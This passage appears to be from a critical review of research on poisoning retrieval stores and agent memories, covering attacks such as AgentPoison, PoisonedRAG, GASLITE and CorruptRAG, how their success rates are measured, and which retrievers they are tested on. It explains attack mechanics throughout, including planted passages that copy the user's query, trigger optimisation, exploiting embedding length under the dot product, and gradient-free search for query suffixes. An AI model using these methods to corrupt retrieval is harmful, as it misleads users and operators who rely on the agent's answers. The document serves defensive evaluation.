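Chen and colleagues' abstract reports that AgentPoison has an average success rate above 80% on each agent. Only the retrieval rate comes near 80%, and even that averages 63.8% for the question-answering agent. The average end-to-end rate, given in the body of the paper, is 62.6%. The end-to-end rate is a better measure of how often the attack does harm, although a third of the results behind it include ordinary wrong answers.

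### Correct answers and refusals

Benign accuracy measures how well the agent still does its normal work. The lower it is, the more likely someone is to notice the attack. Chen and colleagues measure it on queries without the trigger, where a high value is good for the attacker. Zhang and colleagues also report accuracy, but on the attacked questions, where a high value means that the attack failed. Both measures appear as ACC in the results tables.

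The attack success rate leaves out wrong answers other than the attacker's, though an operator cares about those too. When Zhang and colleagues ran black-box PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, the system gave the attacker's answer to 62% of the questions, the correct answer to 27%, and neither to the other 11%.

Pereira and colleagues classify each answer as correct, manipulated (the model gives the attacker's answer) or an abstention (the model declines to answer). Averaged across all their configurations, gpt-oss-120b gave the attacker's answer 16.9 percentage points more often than Llama 4 Scout. Its abstention rate was 8.0 points lower, and its rate of correct answers was 8.8 points lower. About half of the additional successes therefore replaced abstentions, and reporting only correct answers would have missed that half.

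The final answer also depends on much more than the retriever. Zou and colleagues reported 97% success for black-box PoisonedRAG on Natural Questions, compared with 62% in the benchmark. Retrieval success was about 96% in both studies, so the difference must come from the language model, the prompt or the way the researchers judged answers. In the benchmark's test of AgentPoison on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the retriever returned all the planted texts (F1 of 1.00), but the language model still answered every question correctly.

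### Store size and competing texts

Chen and colleagues enlarged their health-records memory because a nearly empty one is easy to attack. But a few relevant records can matter more than hundreds of others. In Sunil and colleagues' test, six legitimate records were enough to stop most of MINJA's attacks.

RAG Security Bench, a benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, tests the effect of competing texts on a larger scale. It covers 13 attacks, seven defences and 15 datasets, made up of five standard question sets and two enlarged versions of each. The enlarged versions add texts that give the correct answers to the target questions. The table shows attack success on Natural Questions.

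| Attack | Original store | Medium enlargement | Large enlargement |
|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| Injected instruction, black-box | 94% | 16% | 8% |
| CorruptRAG, first version | 89% | 14% | 0% |
| CorruptRAG, rewritten version | 88% | 50% | 20% |
| AgentPoison | 99% | 5% | 3% |

The medium enlargement adds only five correct texts per question, or 500 in a store of 2.68 million. This increases the store's size by about 0.02% and barely changes the poisoning rate, so neither can explain the drop. The new texts matter because they compete for the same five places in the results, which is consistent with what Chang and colleagues found about closely matching texts.

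A low poisoning rate is weak evidence that an attack is efficient. Five well-placed texts can fill the top five results whether the store holds ten thousand texts or ten million, but the rate is a thousand times lower in the larger store. The number of planted texts per target question, together with k, is a much better measure of what the attacker has to do.

Most of the drop happens at retrieval. On the medium enlargement, AgentPoison's F1 fell from 1.00 to 0.09, and the F1 of CorruptRAG's first version fell from 0.86 to 0.07. CorruptRAG's rewritten version kept an F1 of 0.40, which probably explains why it still succeeded half the time. PoisonedRAG kept an F1 of 0.48 but misled the model on only 11% of questions, so its texts were also less persuasive when retrieved alongside correct ones.

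The enlarged stores are a severe test because every added text begins with the target question. PoisonedRAG gets its own texts retrieved the same way. An ordinary store will rarely contain five passages that open with a user's exact words, and an operator cannot write such passages without knowing the questions in advance. For a typical store, the success rate of a question-copying attack probably lies between the original and enlarged results.

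Ben-Tov and Sharif's test with an invented phone brand suggests the same conclusion. They also added 200 passages promoting rival phones, some of which directly answered likely questions, but their own optimised advertisements still reached the top ten for most unseen questions. The rival passages were on topic, but none was written around the exact test questions.

The benchmark result for AgentPoison is also limited because Zhang and colleagues adapted the attack to make a question-answering system refuse. The drop from 99% to 5% is weak evidence about an agent that copies actions from its memory, where the competing texts would be records of similar past tasks.

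Pereira and colleagues measured competition differently, by giving the system a second, clean copy of its document collection. This lowered attack success by 4.4 points on average and raised correct answers by 6.0 points. When they poisoned the second copy too, as an attacker with write access to both could, attack success rose by 6.2 points, which more than cancelled the benefit.

### How many results count

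Researchers can also make an attack look stronger by counting results further down the ranking. Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) object in *SentAttack* that earlier attacks on dense retrievers often assumed 1,000 candidates per query, whereas real systems typically return five to ten. Their attack rewrites a document that ranks too low for a chosen query until it ranks higher. The attacker cannot read the retriever's weights but can query it and see the top ten results.

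On a mixed set of MS MARCO documents, 75.4% of the rewritten documents reached the top 100, but only 36.1% reached the top ten. For MS MARCO's shorter passages, Wei and colleagues report that 65.3% reached the top 1,000 and 33.9% reached the top 100, although the lists they call realistic are far shorter than either. Of the documents that began between ranks 101 and 200, 55.4% reached the top ten, compared with 34.9% of those that began below rank 1,000.

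Wei and colleagues also measure how far each document rises:

rank shift = (old rank − new rank) / old rank

A document that rises from rank 1,000 to rank 100 scores 90% on this measure, but a language model that is given only the top ten texts will not receive it.

A high ranking from the retriever is less valuable when a reranker follows. Wei and colleagues passed the retriever's top 100 documents, including their rewritten ones, to a reranker. In the mixed set, 8.2% of the rewritten documents were in the top tenth of the reranked list and 27.6% were in the top half. A random shuffle would have put 10% in the top tenth and 50% in the top half, so the reranker was moving most of them down. Wei and colleagues conclude that the attack remains effective because a noticeable share of the rewritten documents still ranked high, but these results suggest otherwise.

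Passing more texts to the language model has a fairly small effect on attack success. In Pereira and colleagues' tests, increasing the number of texts, k, from two to five raised the share of queries with at least one planted text in the results by 9.2 points. Its average effect on attack success was under 4.4 points, too small to be among the five strongest factors. Zhang and colleagues found that most attacks on the original Natural Questions store worked about equally well at every k tested. On the enlarged stores, a higher k brought in more planted texts but also more correct ones, so the attacks did not become more successful.

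### Results under defences

A perplexity filter removes texts to which a language model assigns low probability, and a vector-length filter removes texts with unusually long embeddings. Ben-Tov and Sharif applied both to stored passages and set each threshold at the highest value found among genuine passages, so that neither filter removed a genuine one. Both filters worked well against the standard version of GASLITE, because its passages contain strings of unrelated words and also tend to have very long embeddings when the targeted retriever uses the dot product.

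Zhang and colleagues tested the same two kinds of filter on Natural Questions and found that they made little difference to most attacks in RAG Security Bench. This is unsurprising, since many of these attacks use fluent sentences written by a language model. The benchmark also uses cosine similarity by default, so an attacker gains nothing from a long embedding and the vector-length filter has little to detect. Attacks adapted to a filter generally regain part of their success, so tests with unadapted attacks tend to overstate the protection a filter provides.

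Chen and colleagues applied their perplexity filter to the user's query. On the driving agent, it cut GCG's end-to-end success rate from 37.8% to 4.6% but AgentPoison's only from 56.8% to 47.2%, because AgentPoison's triggers read more naturally. On the question-answering agent, GCG's rate fell to 24.0%, below the unattacked agent's error rate in every set-up. This is possible only if a blocked query counts as a failed attack. However, a user whose query is blocked gets no answer, which may suit an attacker who wants to disrupt the service.

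Rephrasing the query worked best as a defence on the health-records agent, where AgentPoison's end-to-end rate fell from 58.3% to 17.0%. On the question-answering agent, retrieval success rose from 65.5% to 94.4% under this defence, and to between 85% and 93% when Chen and colleagues damaged the trigger. In the damaged-trigger tests, benign accuracy fell from 65.7% to about 50%, although the queries used to measure it contain no trigger. Something else must have differed between these runs and the main experiment, so the before-and-after comparison for this agent is unreliable.

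Other defences change the prompt or how the system uses retrieved texts. Zhang and colleagues found that these helped against attacks that cause refusals but much less against attacks that plant a chosen false answer. TrustRAG, which combines filtering with changes to how the model handles retrieved texts, reduced attack success more than the others but made the system less accurate. A defence that discards most retrieved texts would stop nearly every attack, but it would also deprive the agent of the information it needs. A defence's attack success rate therefore means little unless researchers also report its accuracy on ordinary queries.

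## Choosing retrievers for wide use, open weights or precedent

An attack's success rate against one retriever is informative about other agents only if their retrievers behave similarly, so the reasons for choosing that retriever matter. Some researchers explain their choice in detail, others briefly in an appendix, and some not at all.

### The reasons researchers give

Two attacks that differ from ordinary corpus poisoning show how much researchers' reasons for choosing a retriever vary. In *Whispers in Grammars*, Long, Deng and colleagues (2024) poisoned a retriever's training data so that it returns planted passages when a query contains a grammatical mistake. In *DeRAG*, Wang and Yu (2025) left the document store unchanged and added a few tokens to the user's query, which raised a chosen wrong document in the ranking. The table compares the reasons in these two studies with those in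 four others.

| Study | Retrievers attacked | Reason for the choice |
|---|---|---|
| Ben-Tov and Sharif | Nine dense retrievers, including MiniLM, Contriever and ANCE | Accuracy, popularity, varied architecture, "extensive usage in prior work" and small size |
| Li and colleagues | Eight dense retrievers, six of them built on large language models | They "dominate current leaderboards and are widely deployed" |
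| Wang and Yu | BERT as a dense retriever, and BM25 | Dense retrievers are "more robust than sparse retrievers" |
| Chen and colleagues | Five dense retrievers and a commercial embedding model | Dense retrievers are "much more widely adopted in LLM agent systems" and more accurate |
| Long and colleagues | DPR, and Contriever in an appendix | Such retrievers are "widely adopted in the research areas" concerned |
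| *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* | Contriever and ANCE, and BM25 in an appendix | None in the description of the set-up |

Ben-Tov and Sharif have the most defensible list of retrievers because they used more than one criterion to choose it. Five of their nine retrievers use cosine similarity and four use the dot product, and the models also differ in how they combine token outputs into one embedding. Ben-Tov and Sharif criticise earlier attack researchers for ignoring popularity, which they call "an important security factor", and for concentrating on dot-product models.

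Chen and colleagues give their reason in an appendix to the AgentPoison paper, citing only REALM. REALM can support at most the claim about accuracy. It dates from 2020, before developers had built many agents on large language models, so it can't show which retrievers those agents use.

For their main results, Chen and colleagues "manually selected" one "representative retriever" from each of their two training groups, without explaining what makes either representative. They used ready-made copies of DPR and REALM for the question-answering and health-records agents. For the driving agent, they trained both retrievers on that agent's published data because its queries consist largely of numbers. This reason is better than the two in the appendix because it concerns whether the retriever suits the agent under attack.

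Wang and Yu want a difficult target, which makes sense for showing how strong an attack is but is a poor way to measure risk, since a real attacker would prefer an easy one. Their dense retriever is also an odd choice because it is BERT as Google released it, with no training for retrieval, and few operators would use it that way. In stores of only 1,000 documents, even random suffixes brought the wrong document into the top ten for 12% to 76% of queries, depending on the dataset.

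Long and colleagues claim only that researchers use DPR widely, which is true and easy to check. DPR also suits their attack, which needs a public training recipe and public training data they can tamper with.

### The argument from use

Popularity, deployment and adoption all appeal to the same argument:

1. Deployed agents mostly use retrievers of a certain type.
2. A flaw in that type therefore affects many people.
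3. Researchers should therefore test that type first.

The conclusion is sensible if the premises are true. Tests take time and computing power, and a flaw in a retriever that hardly anyone runs would threaten few people.

The second step depends on who can write to the store and what the agent can do with the results, as well as on the number of users. An attack on an obscure retriever in a hospital's agent could do more damage than an attack on a popular one that searches recipes. The argument also assumes that retrievers of one type share their flaws, but Li and colleagues found that the same attack almost always succeeded against one dense retriever and never against another.

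The studies offer little evidence for the first premise, which is a factual claim. Li and colleagues cite nothing for "widely deployed", although they use the phrase to justify leaving out late-interaction retrievers such as ColBERT. Ben-Tov and Sharif, however, report that by February 2025 people had downloaded MiniLM more than 300 million times from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, and that its name appeared more than 70,000 times in code projects on GitHub.

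However, download counts don't reliably measure how widely a model is deployed. A developer's automated tests may download the model on every run, adding thousands of downloads but no users, while a company with a million customers may download it only once. Commercial models that run on their owner's servers aren't downloaded, so download counts can't show whether agents mostly use open or closed models. Counts of GitHub projects are also unreliable, because they include tutorials and abandoned experiments as well as working products.

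Li and colleagues list the licence for each model they tested, and three of their eight dense retrievers (Contriever, Linq and ReasonIR) have a Creative Commons licence that forbids commercial use. A company could ask for separate permission but would more likely pick one of the many models without this restriction. Contriever is one of the most common targets in attack research, so at least part of that research concerns a model that companies have a legal reason to avoid in commercial products.

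### What deployed agents search with

Product documentation is better evidence than download counts because it describes how a product searches by default. The table draws on OpenAI's *Retrieval* guide, Oracle's *File Search and Retrieval in OCI Generative AI*, and Rahmfeld's *Are File Systems All You Need?* (2026), a comparison on the blog of Onyx, which makes an enterprise assistant. The entries for coding assistants come from *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?* (2026), except Cursor, which Ben-Tov and Sharif list along with OpenWebUI.

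| Product | Purpose | How it finds texts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's file search | Searches files that a developer uploads | Embeddings and keywords |
| Oracle's file search | The same | Embeddings and keywords |
| Onyx chat | Answers questions about a company's documents | Embeddings and keywords |
| Onyx Craft, a test version | Carries out tasks with a company's documents | File names and exact text search |
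| OpenWebUI | Chat program that people can run themselves | Embeddings, by default from MiniLM |
| Copilot Workspace, Claude Code, Gemini Code Assist | Write and repair software | Mostly exact text search |
| Cursor | Writes and repairs software | Embeddings |

OpenAI has described its older file search tool in the most detail. According to OpenAI, the tool rewrites the user's query, splits complicated queries into several searches, searches by both keyword and embedding, and reranks the results. It then passes up to 20 chunks of text, each at most 800 tokens long, to the model. The embeddings come from text-embedding-3-large, a commercial model with unpublished weights, and are shortened to 256 dimensions.

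OpenAI's *Assistants File Search* gives August 26, 2026 as the shutdown date for the interface to its older file search tool. The replacement also combines semantic and keyword search, and OpenAI's *Using file search tool in the Responses API* attributes its relevance scores to a ranker that uses both. *File Search Tool*, a third-party copy of documentation for agents on Microsoft's Azure cloud, lists the same steps and embedding model as OpenAI's older tool. Microsoft may therefore use a very similar system, but a copy is weaker evidence than Microsoft's own page.

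OpenAI's current guide gives reciprocal rank fusion as the method for merging the two rankings. In its usual form, each text gets the score

score = w₁ / (60 + embedding rank) + w₂ / (60 + keyword rank)

The developer can adjust the weights w₁ and w₂. If both are 1, a text that ranks first by embedding but is missing from the keyword ranking scores 1/61, or 0.016. A text that ranks tenth in both rankings scores 2/70, or 0.029, and is placed higher. A planted text that would rank first in a purely dense system may therefore rank lower in this one.

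These products don't fit Chen and colleagues' claim that agents use dense retrievers much more widely than sparse ones, since a hybrid system uses both. The claim may have been more accurate for research agents in 2024, though some of those were exceptions too. For example, the health-records agent that Sunil and colleagues tested compared records by edit distance and used no embeddings.

Many coding assistants rely on grep, a program that lists every line containing a given string or pattern. The model searches for a keyword, reads the matching lines, revises its guess about where the relevant code is, and searches again. According to *How Much Static Structure Do Code Agents Need?*, developers prefer this method because it is simple, works with any programming language and copes with unfinished code. Grep doesn't rank texts by relevance, so optimising a text's embedding would not help an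 attacker. The planted text would have to contain the words the model searches for.

Memory software still seems to rely heavily on embeddings. MemPoison, which works by steering embeddings, succeeded against A-Mem, LangMem and Mem0. This reliance could change, since agents in *Is Grep All You Need?* (2026) answered questions about long chat histories more accurately with grep than with embedding search. Agents that search the live web usually depend on commercial search engines, whose operators combine many ranking signals and publish few details about them.

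So the first premise is true only in a weak form. Many deployed agents do compare embeddings at some point, but hosted services add keyword search and often a reranker, and some coding assistants barely use embeddings. Most attack studies test a single open dense retriever that passes its results directly to the language model. Of the products in the table, OpenWebUI is closest to this setup. We can't tell how many people use each arrangement from the documentation, because it only describes default settings.

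### Open weights

Open weights are a good reason to choose a retriever if the aim is to find the worst case, because they allow gradient attacks. They also let other researchers repeat the experiment on exactly the same model. Open models are serious candidates for real use too. Ben-Tov and Sharif counted seven open models among the ten best retrievers on a public leaderboard in 2025, and note that the search software Meilisearch uses open models.

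The drawback is that the choice of retrievers to test then depends partly on the attack method. Li and colleagues include BM25 when they compare accuracy but leave it out of their poisoning tests, partly because it has no learnable parameters and so no gradients to follow. Their other reason is to keep the same set of models throughout, so they also leave BM25 out of their tests with misspelled and reworded queries, which don't involve gradients. An operator therefore can't tell from their results whether adding BM25 to a dense retriever would make the search more or less robust.

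Closed commercial models are ruled out for the same reason. Chen and colleagues tested their triggers on OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, but they first had to optimise them on open models. They acknowledge this dependence on white-box access as a limitation. They also suggest that an attacker could use a public model to prepare an attack on a private agent, but this works only if triggers transfer well between retrievers.

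Researchers can also attack closed models directly, without gradients. Wang and Yu use differential evolution, which improves a population of candidate solutions by combining them. For each candidate suffix s, the method picks three others, a, b and c, represents their tokens as numbers, and computes

m = a + F × (b − c)

where F controls the size of the change. It converts m back into the nearest real tokens and swaps some of them into s. The new suffix replaces the old one if it has a lower loss,

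L(s) = max(0, τ − sim(q ⊕ s, d))

Here q ⊕ s is the query with the suffix added, d is the document the attacker wants to promote, and τ is the similarity between the altered query and the text in kth place. For example, with k = 10, if the tenth text has a similarity of 0.80 and d has a similarity of 0.72, then the loss is 0.08. The loss reaches zero when d enters the top ten. To compute it, the attacker needs the similarity scores but not the retriever's weights.

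Wang and Yu tested the method on 100 queries from each of four datasets. With suffixes averaging one to three tokens, the wrong document reached the top ten for every query on MS MARCO and for 52% to 57% of queries on the other three datasets. GGPP, an older attack that uses gradients, also succeeded on every MS MARCO query and on 46% to 55% of queries on the other three. The attack without gradients was therefore about as effective, at least on this weak retriever.

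Wang and Yu's method needs only scores, so they could have attacked a commercial embedding model, but they chose BERT. Cost was probably not the reason, since Chang and colleagues' gradient-free search cost only $0.21 per query with an OpenAI embedding model, and differential evolution takes far fewer steps. The need for gradients therefore does little to justify leaving out the closed models that hosted services use.

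### Precedent

A researcher who uses the same retriever as earlier studies can compare results with theirs directly. Long and colleagues follow Karpukhin and colleagues' DPR experiments "for direct comparison", using the same 21 million Wikipedia passages and five question sets. This is particularly useful because their attack is meant to preserve the retriever's accuracy on ordinary queries, which readers can check against the figures Karpukhin and colleagues published for an untouched DPR.

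The size of the inherited store also affects how large the attack looks. Long and colleagues call their poisoning rate of 0.048% minimal, but in a store of that size it amounts to about 10,000 planted passages.

*Reranker Helps, but Not Enough* shows a benefit and a drawback of choosing retrievers by precedent. It uses the same three question sets as PoisonedRAG, the same number of planted texts per question and two of the same retrievers, ANCE and Contriever. That makes it easier to see what the new element, a reranker, adds. But the paper dates from November 2026, while ANCE dates from 2020 and Contriever from 2021. Someone who runs a newer retriever, such as Qwen3-Embedding, learns little about their own system from the results.

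Precedent also tends to perpetuate itself. Researchers need to compare a new attack with older ones, which is easiest with the retriever used to test the older attacks. Their results then give the next researcher another reason to choose the same model. Contriever is a poor default because Ben-Tov and Sharif found it unusually easy to poison.

Researchers can avoid most of this problem by testing an old retriever alongside newer ones. Ben-Tov and Sharif did this, and could notice Contriever's weakness only because they had eight other models to compare it with. Li and colleagues also keep Contriever as a baseline, next to seven dense retrievers released in 2024 and 2025. Adding one familiar model takes little effort and lets readers compare the results with earlier studies.

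### Computing costs

Attacks on large retrievers take a lot of compute. GASLITE runs 100 rounds for each planted passage and tests up to 2,560 token replacements per round, so one passage can take up to 256,000 encoder runs, not counting the gradients. Ben-Tov and Sharif planted a total of 720 passages in their topic-level test of nine retrievers, which amounts to up to 184 million runs.

The models used in these tests have about 110 million parameters. The largest Qwen3-Embedding model has 8 billion, over 70 times as many, and the computation for each run grows roughly in proportion. A research group with a fixed budget would have to test far fewer retrievers, topics or passages if it used only models of that size.

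Small retrievers are also a realistic choice, because operators face similar computing demands. They have to embed every text in the store, and do it again whenever they switch models. Ben-Tov and Sharif describe efficiency as desirable for large collections. Someone who runs OpenWebUI on a personal computer has even more reason to prefer a small model.

However, results for small models may not apply to large ones. Li and colleagues attacked three sizes of Qwen3-Embedding with 50 planted passages each. On HotpotQA, at least one planted passage reached the top 20 for 25.1% of queries with the smallest model and 11.0% with the largest. But on Natural Questions, the middle-sized model resisted the attack slightly better than the largest.

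Large models may also look safer than they are if researchers have tuned an attack on small ones. Ben-Tov and Sharif found that Stella, a retriever with 1.5 billion parameters, was slightly more robust than their small models were on average. They suspect that GASLITE would do better against it with settings optimised for larger models. Until someone tries this, it is hard to tell how much of the difference comes from the retriever rather than the attack.

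Limited compute can also keep an entire kind of attack out of an evaluation. Someone who can't read a retriever's weights can train a surrogate, a model that imitates its results, and then use the surrogate's gradients. Li and colleagues ran their experiments on a national supercomputer but still thought that training good surrogates for several large retrievers would take too much compute, and they worried that a poor surrogate would make its target look safer than it is. Instead, they optimised passages for one retriever and planted them unchanged in the stores of the others, which almost never worked. They call surrogate attacks "an important open threat model", and an attacker would need a surrogate to use gradients against a closed commercial retriever.

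## Choosing retrievers because they are accurate

Many researchers also choose retrievers for their accuracy. Chen and colleagues gave this as a reason for attacking dense retrievers with AgentPoison, and Ben-Tov and Sharif put benchmark performance first in their list of criteria. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Operators want accurate search, so they use, or will soon use, the retrievers that score best on benchmarks.
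2. If an attack works on one of the best retrievers, nobody can dismiss it as the fault of a poor model.
3. Researchers should therefore test the most accurate retrievers.

Choosing accurate retrievers is a reasonable way to look for flaws that will matter in practice. But a successful attack on a top retriever does not by itself show that weaker retrievers are at least as easy to poison, though readers may take it that way. That conclusion follows only if accurate retrievers are also the most robust, and the evidence for this is mixed.

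### Leaderboards and operators

According to *Choosing a Text Embedding Model*, MTEB fixes the datasets and metrics so that anyone can compare two models' scores directly, and many developers cite it when they release a new model. Some people who build search systems choose retrievers from its rankings. For example, *A Systematic Evaluation of Retrieval-Augmented Generation and Language Models for Space Operations* (2026) took eight retrievers from a multilingual version of the MTEB leaderboard. However, the same paper advises anyone who adds a reranker to prefer a first retriever that is fast and misses few relevant texts, such as BM25, so an operator may have good reason not to choose the top-ranked model.

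The top-ranked embedding models also change quickly. In 2025, Ben-Tov and Sharif picked Qwen3-Embedding as one of the top-ranked models on MTEB. The same year, the developers of Octen, another model family, announced in a post that it had taken first place on RTEB, a retrieval-only leaderboard. *The TellTail of Embeddings* (2026) cites that post.

*Beyond the Final Embedding* (October 2026) tested three sizes of Qwen3-Embedding on records of past conversations and on documents. The smallest model found 65.6% of the relevant texts in its top ten results, the middle-sized one 62.5% and the largest 69.1%. Larger Qwen3 models generally do better on standard benchmarks, but here the middle-sized model did worse than the smallest, so a benchmark ranking is an imperfect guide to how well a retriever will search an agent's memory.

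### Accuracy and poisoning in the same retrievers

Li and colleagues measured both accuracy and resistance to poisoning. For accuracy, they ran nine retrievers on 30 datasets. A plain average would depend heavily on which datasets happen to be hard, so they fitted a statistical model that splits each score into parts:

score = baseline + retriever + task + (retriever × task) + dataset difficulty + query difficulty + error

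They used this to estimate each retriever's score on a dataset of average difficulty for each of 11 kinds of task. The accuracy column below averages those estimates, on a scale from 0 to 100. The last three columns show the share of test questions for which at least one of 50 planted texts reached the top 20.

| Retriever | Parameters | Accuracy | Natural Questions | MS MARCO | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
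| Qwen3-Embedding | 8 billion | 49.1 | 5.2% | 0.3% | 11.0% |
| GTE | 7 billion | 48.1 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Linq | 7 billion | 47.9 | 14.8% | 0.7% | 43.8% |
| DIVER | 4 billion | 42.5 | 20.7% | 8.4% | 13.5% |
| ReasonIR | 8 billion | 41.3 | 3.8% | 0.1% | 0.7% |
| ReasonEmbed | 8 billion | 38.6 | 11.9% | 10.1% | 24.1% |
| BGE-M3 | 0.56 billion | 38.3 | 21.2% | 6.1% | 55.0% |
| Contriever | 0.11 billion | 36.9 | 94.8% | 89.3% | 99.5% |
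| BM25 | None | 30.4 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

The least accurate dense retriever, Contriever, is by far the easiest to poison, and two of the most accurate, GTE and Qwen3-Embedding, are among the hardest. The link is much weaker without Contriever. Across the other seven dense retrievers, the correlation between accuracy and attack success on Natural Questions is about −0.5, which could easily arise by chance with so few models.

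Retrievers with similar accuracy can differ widely in how vulnerable they are to attack. ReasonIR and DIVER, both trained for questions that require reasoning, are about equally accurate, but on Natural Questions the attack reached the top 20 results more than five times as often with DIVER. Vulnerability also depends on the question set. Linq looks almost immune on MS MARCO, but the attack succeeded against it for 43.8% of questions on HotpotQA.

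No single retriever is the most accurate on every task. On Touché-2020, a collection of arguments, BM25 scored 44.4 and the best dense retriever 35.7. ReasonEmbed averaged 37.9 on BRIGHT, compared with 22.7 for Qwen3-Embedding, but on finding duplicate questions from the website Quora, ReasonEmbed scored 48.5 and Qwen3-Embedding 89.0. If operators choose retrievers for their accuracy, one whose agent answers maths questions and one whose agent handles customer enquiries could therefore test different models.

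Among the small retrievers that Ben-Tov and Sharif tested, the link between accuracy and robustness disappears or reverses. The table gives each retriever's accuracy on MS MARCO, from 0 to 100, and the share of unseen queries for which a passage made with GASLITE reached the top ten. The attacker planted 10 passages for queries on one topic and 100 for queries on all subjects.

| Retriever | Similarity measure | Accuracy | One topic | All subjects |
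|---|---|---|---|---|
| E5 | Cosine | 41.8 | 70.4% | 9.5% |
| Arctic | Cosine | 41.8 | 79.0% | 18.6% |
| GTR-T5 | Cosine | 41.2 | 45.0% | 3.4% |
| mMPNet | Dot product | 40.7 | 55.6% | 5.7% |
| Contriever-MS | Dot product | 40.7 | 99.9% | 53.9% |
| aMPNet | Cosine | 39.7 | 26.5% | 0.5% |
| ANCE | Dot product | 38.8 | 61.0% | 12.9% |
| MiniLM | Cosine | 36.5 | 37.9% | 0.9% |
| Contriever | Dot product | 20.6 | 100.0% | 93.6% |

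E5 and Arctic are the most accurate retrievers, but they were easier to attack on a single topic than every other model except the two Contriever models. MiniLM is less accurate than every model except Contriever and was the second hardest to attack. The correlation between accuracy and topic-level attack success is about −0.4 across all nine models, which suggests that accurate models are safer, but about +0.5 without Contriever, which suggests the opposite. Because removing one model reverses the result, it is too weak to guide the choice of retriever.

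There is little reason to expect a close link in the first place. Accuracy benchmarks test how well a retriever orders texts that people wrote for ordinary purposes. An attacker looks for the worst text that anyone could write, which may be a string of words that no benchmark contains. With sₖ(q) for the similarity between query q and the genuine text in kth place, a retriever's weakness to a single planted text p is

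max over p of the share of queries for which sim(q, p) > sₖ(q)

Two retrievers could rank every genuine text identically and still differ widely on this measure.

### Two results for Qwen3-Embedding

The two studies seem to disagree most about Qwen3-Embedding. In Li and colleagues' main test, the attack succeeded for at most 11.0% of questions. Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked the smallest model in the family and reached the top ten for 43.0% of unseen queries. They describe this as comparable to the average small retriever, but the average for the nine small retrievers in their results is about 64%, or 54% without the two Contriever models, so Qwen3-Embedding resisted the attack somewhat better than average. It was still easier to attack than MiniLM or aMPNet, and the attack's success rate varied from 26% for queries about the iPhone to 74% for those about Harry Potter.

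| | Li and colleagues | Ben-Tov and Sharif |
|---|---|---|
| Model size | 8 billion in the main test | 0.6 billion |
| Attack | A faster version of Zhong and colleagues' method | GASLITE |
| Planted texts | 50, each with 50 free tokens | 10, each with a fixed message and 100 free tokens |
| Queries | A whole question set | One topic |
| Success | A planted text in the top 20 | A planted text in the top ten |
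| Result | 0.3% to 11.0% | 43.0% |

Model size explains part of the gap. Li and colleagues' attack on the 0.6-billion-parameter model succeeded on 25.1% of HotpotQA questions, which is much closer to 43.0%.

The breadth of the queries probably explains more. Against aMPNet, GASLITE got planted passages into the top ten for 0.5% of queries on all subjects but 26.5% of queries on one topic, even though the attacker planted ten times as many passages for the broad queries. A retriever can therefore look almost immune in a test with broad queries, such as Li and colleagues', and still be easy to exploit for someone who wants to spread a rumour about one politician.

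How robust a retriever appears also depends on the strength of the attack. Ben-Tov and Sharif also ran Zhong and colleagues' original method on the same models. With 100 planted passages on Natural Questions and E5 as the retriever, that method got a planted passage into the top ten for 8.1% of queries, while GASLITE did so for 45.4%. A researcher with only the older method would have concluded that E5 is fairly robust.

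Even an attack success rate of zero doesn't prove that a retriever is robust, because a stronger attack might succeed. When the attacker could plant only one passage per topic, the older method succeeded for 0.2% of queries with GTR-T5, while GASLITE succeeded for 17.0%. GTE's zero in Li and colleagues' test may reflect real robustness, since the same attack worked on other large models. It may also mean that the attack's search for words fails on GTE for a reason that a better search would overcome. Ben-Tov and Sharif attacked GTE-ModernBERT with 53.5% success, but that model shares little with the 7-billion-parameter GTE beyond its name and developer.

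Comparing GASLITE with an ideal attack helps to distinguish a robust retriever from a weak attack. In the ideal attack, which Ben-Tov and Sharif calculated, each planted text has exactly the average embedding of its queries. For queries on all subjects, this attack would reach the top ten for 1.3% of queries with MiniLM, barely more than GASLITE's 0.9%. GASLITE's low success rate against MiniLM therefore comes mostly from the way MiniLM spreads queries out. With E5, the ideal attack would succeed for 47.1% of queries and GASLITE managed 9.5%, so a better search could do far more damage. The calculation doesn't require a search for words, so checking GTE this way would take little compute. The ideal attack isn't a strict upper limit, because an attacker might group the queries better or, with the dot product, use longer vectors.

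An attacker can copy a known question without any search, and a retriever's accuracy gives no protection against this. When Ben-Tov and Sharif attached a copied query to an unrelated toxic statement, the small Qwen3-Embedding model ranked the text in the top ten for every query and first for 98% of them. The attack was less successful against all nine older retrievers. A retriever that is good at recognising a match will give a high score to a text that contains the query word for word.

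### Dot products and long vectors

Contriever's extreme weakness is probably due largely to its similarity measure, the dot product, which lets an attacker raise a text's rank by making its embedding longer.

*Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval*, an earlier study by three members of Li's team, measured embedding lengths on ArguAna. With Contriever, the embeddings of ordinary passages had an average length of 1.69, and those of planted passages 8.51. With Dragon+, a more accurate retriever that also uses the dot product, the averages were 65.65 and 70.87.

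The dot product equals |q| |d| cos(q, d), so these figures show how closely a planted passage must match the query. Suppose a genuine passage of average length has a cosine of 0.80 with the query. A planted passage of average length then needs a cosine of

0.80 × 1.69 / 8.51 = 0.16 with Contriever

0.80 × 65.65 / 70.87 = 0.74 with Dragon+

Contriever can rank a passage first even when it is almost unrelated to the query. One planted passage can therefore rank first for queries on many subjects, without its embedding pointing very closely towards any of theirs.

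Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence that the similarity measure itself matters. When they switched their benchmark from cosine similarity to the dot product, the system became easier to poison, especially for attackers who knew the retriever's weights. Comparisons between different models are less clear. In Ben-Tov and Sharif's topic-level test, the four dot-product retrievers average 79% and the five cosine retrievers 52%, but the dot-product average falls to 58% without the two Contriever models.

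Attackers can therefore exploit the dot product, but some retrievers limit how much they can gain from it. All the retrievers in *Reproducing HotFlip for Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Dense Retrieval* use the dot product, yet the success rate of 50 planted passages on Natural Questions queries ranged from 12.0% with one version of DPR to 99.4% with Contriever. ANCE rescales its output in its final step, which probably keeps all its embeddings at similar lengths. According to Ben-Tov and Sharif, it is still unknown what limits the lengths of mMPNet's embeddings.

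In Li and colleagues' main comparison, Contriever is the oldest and smallest retriever and the only one that uses the dot product. The gap between its 94.8% and Qwen3-Embedding's 5.2% therefore doesn't measure how much robustness comes from using a large language model as the encoder. BGE-M3, a BERT-type retriever that uses cosine similarity, is a fairer comparison, and at 21.2% it was about as easy to poison as DIVER.

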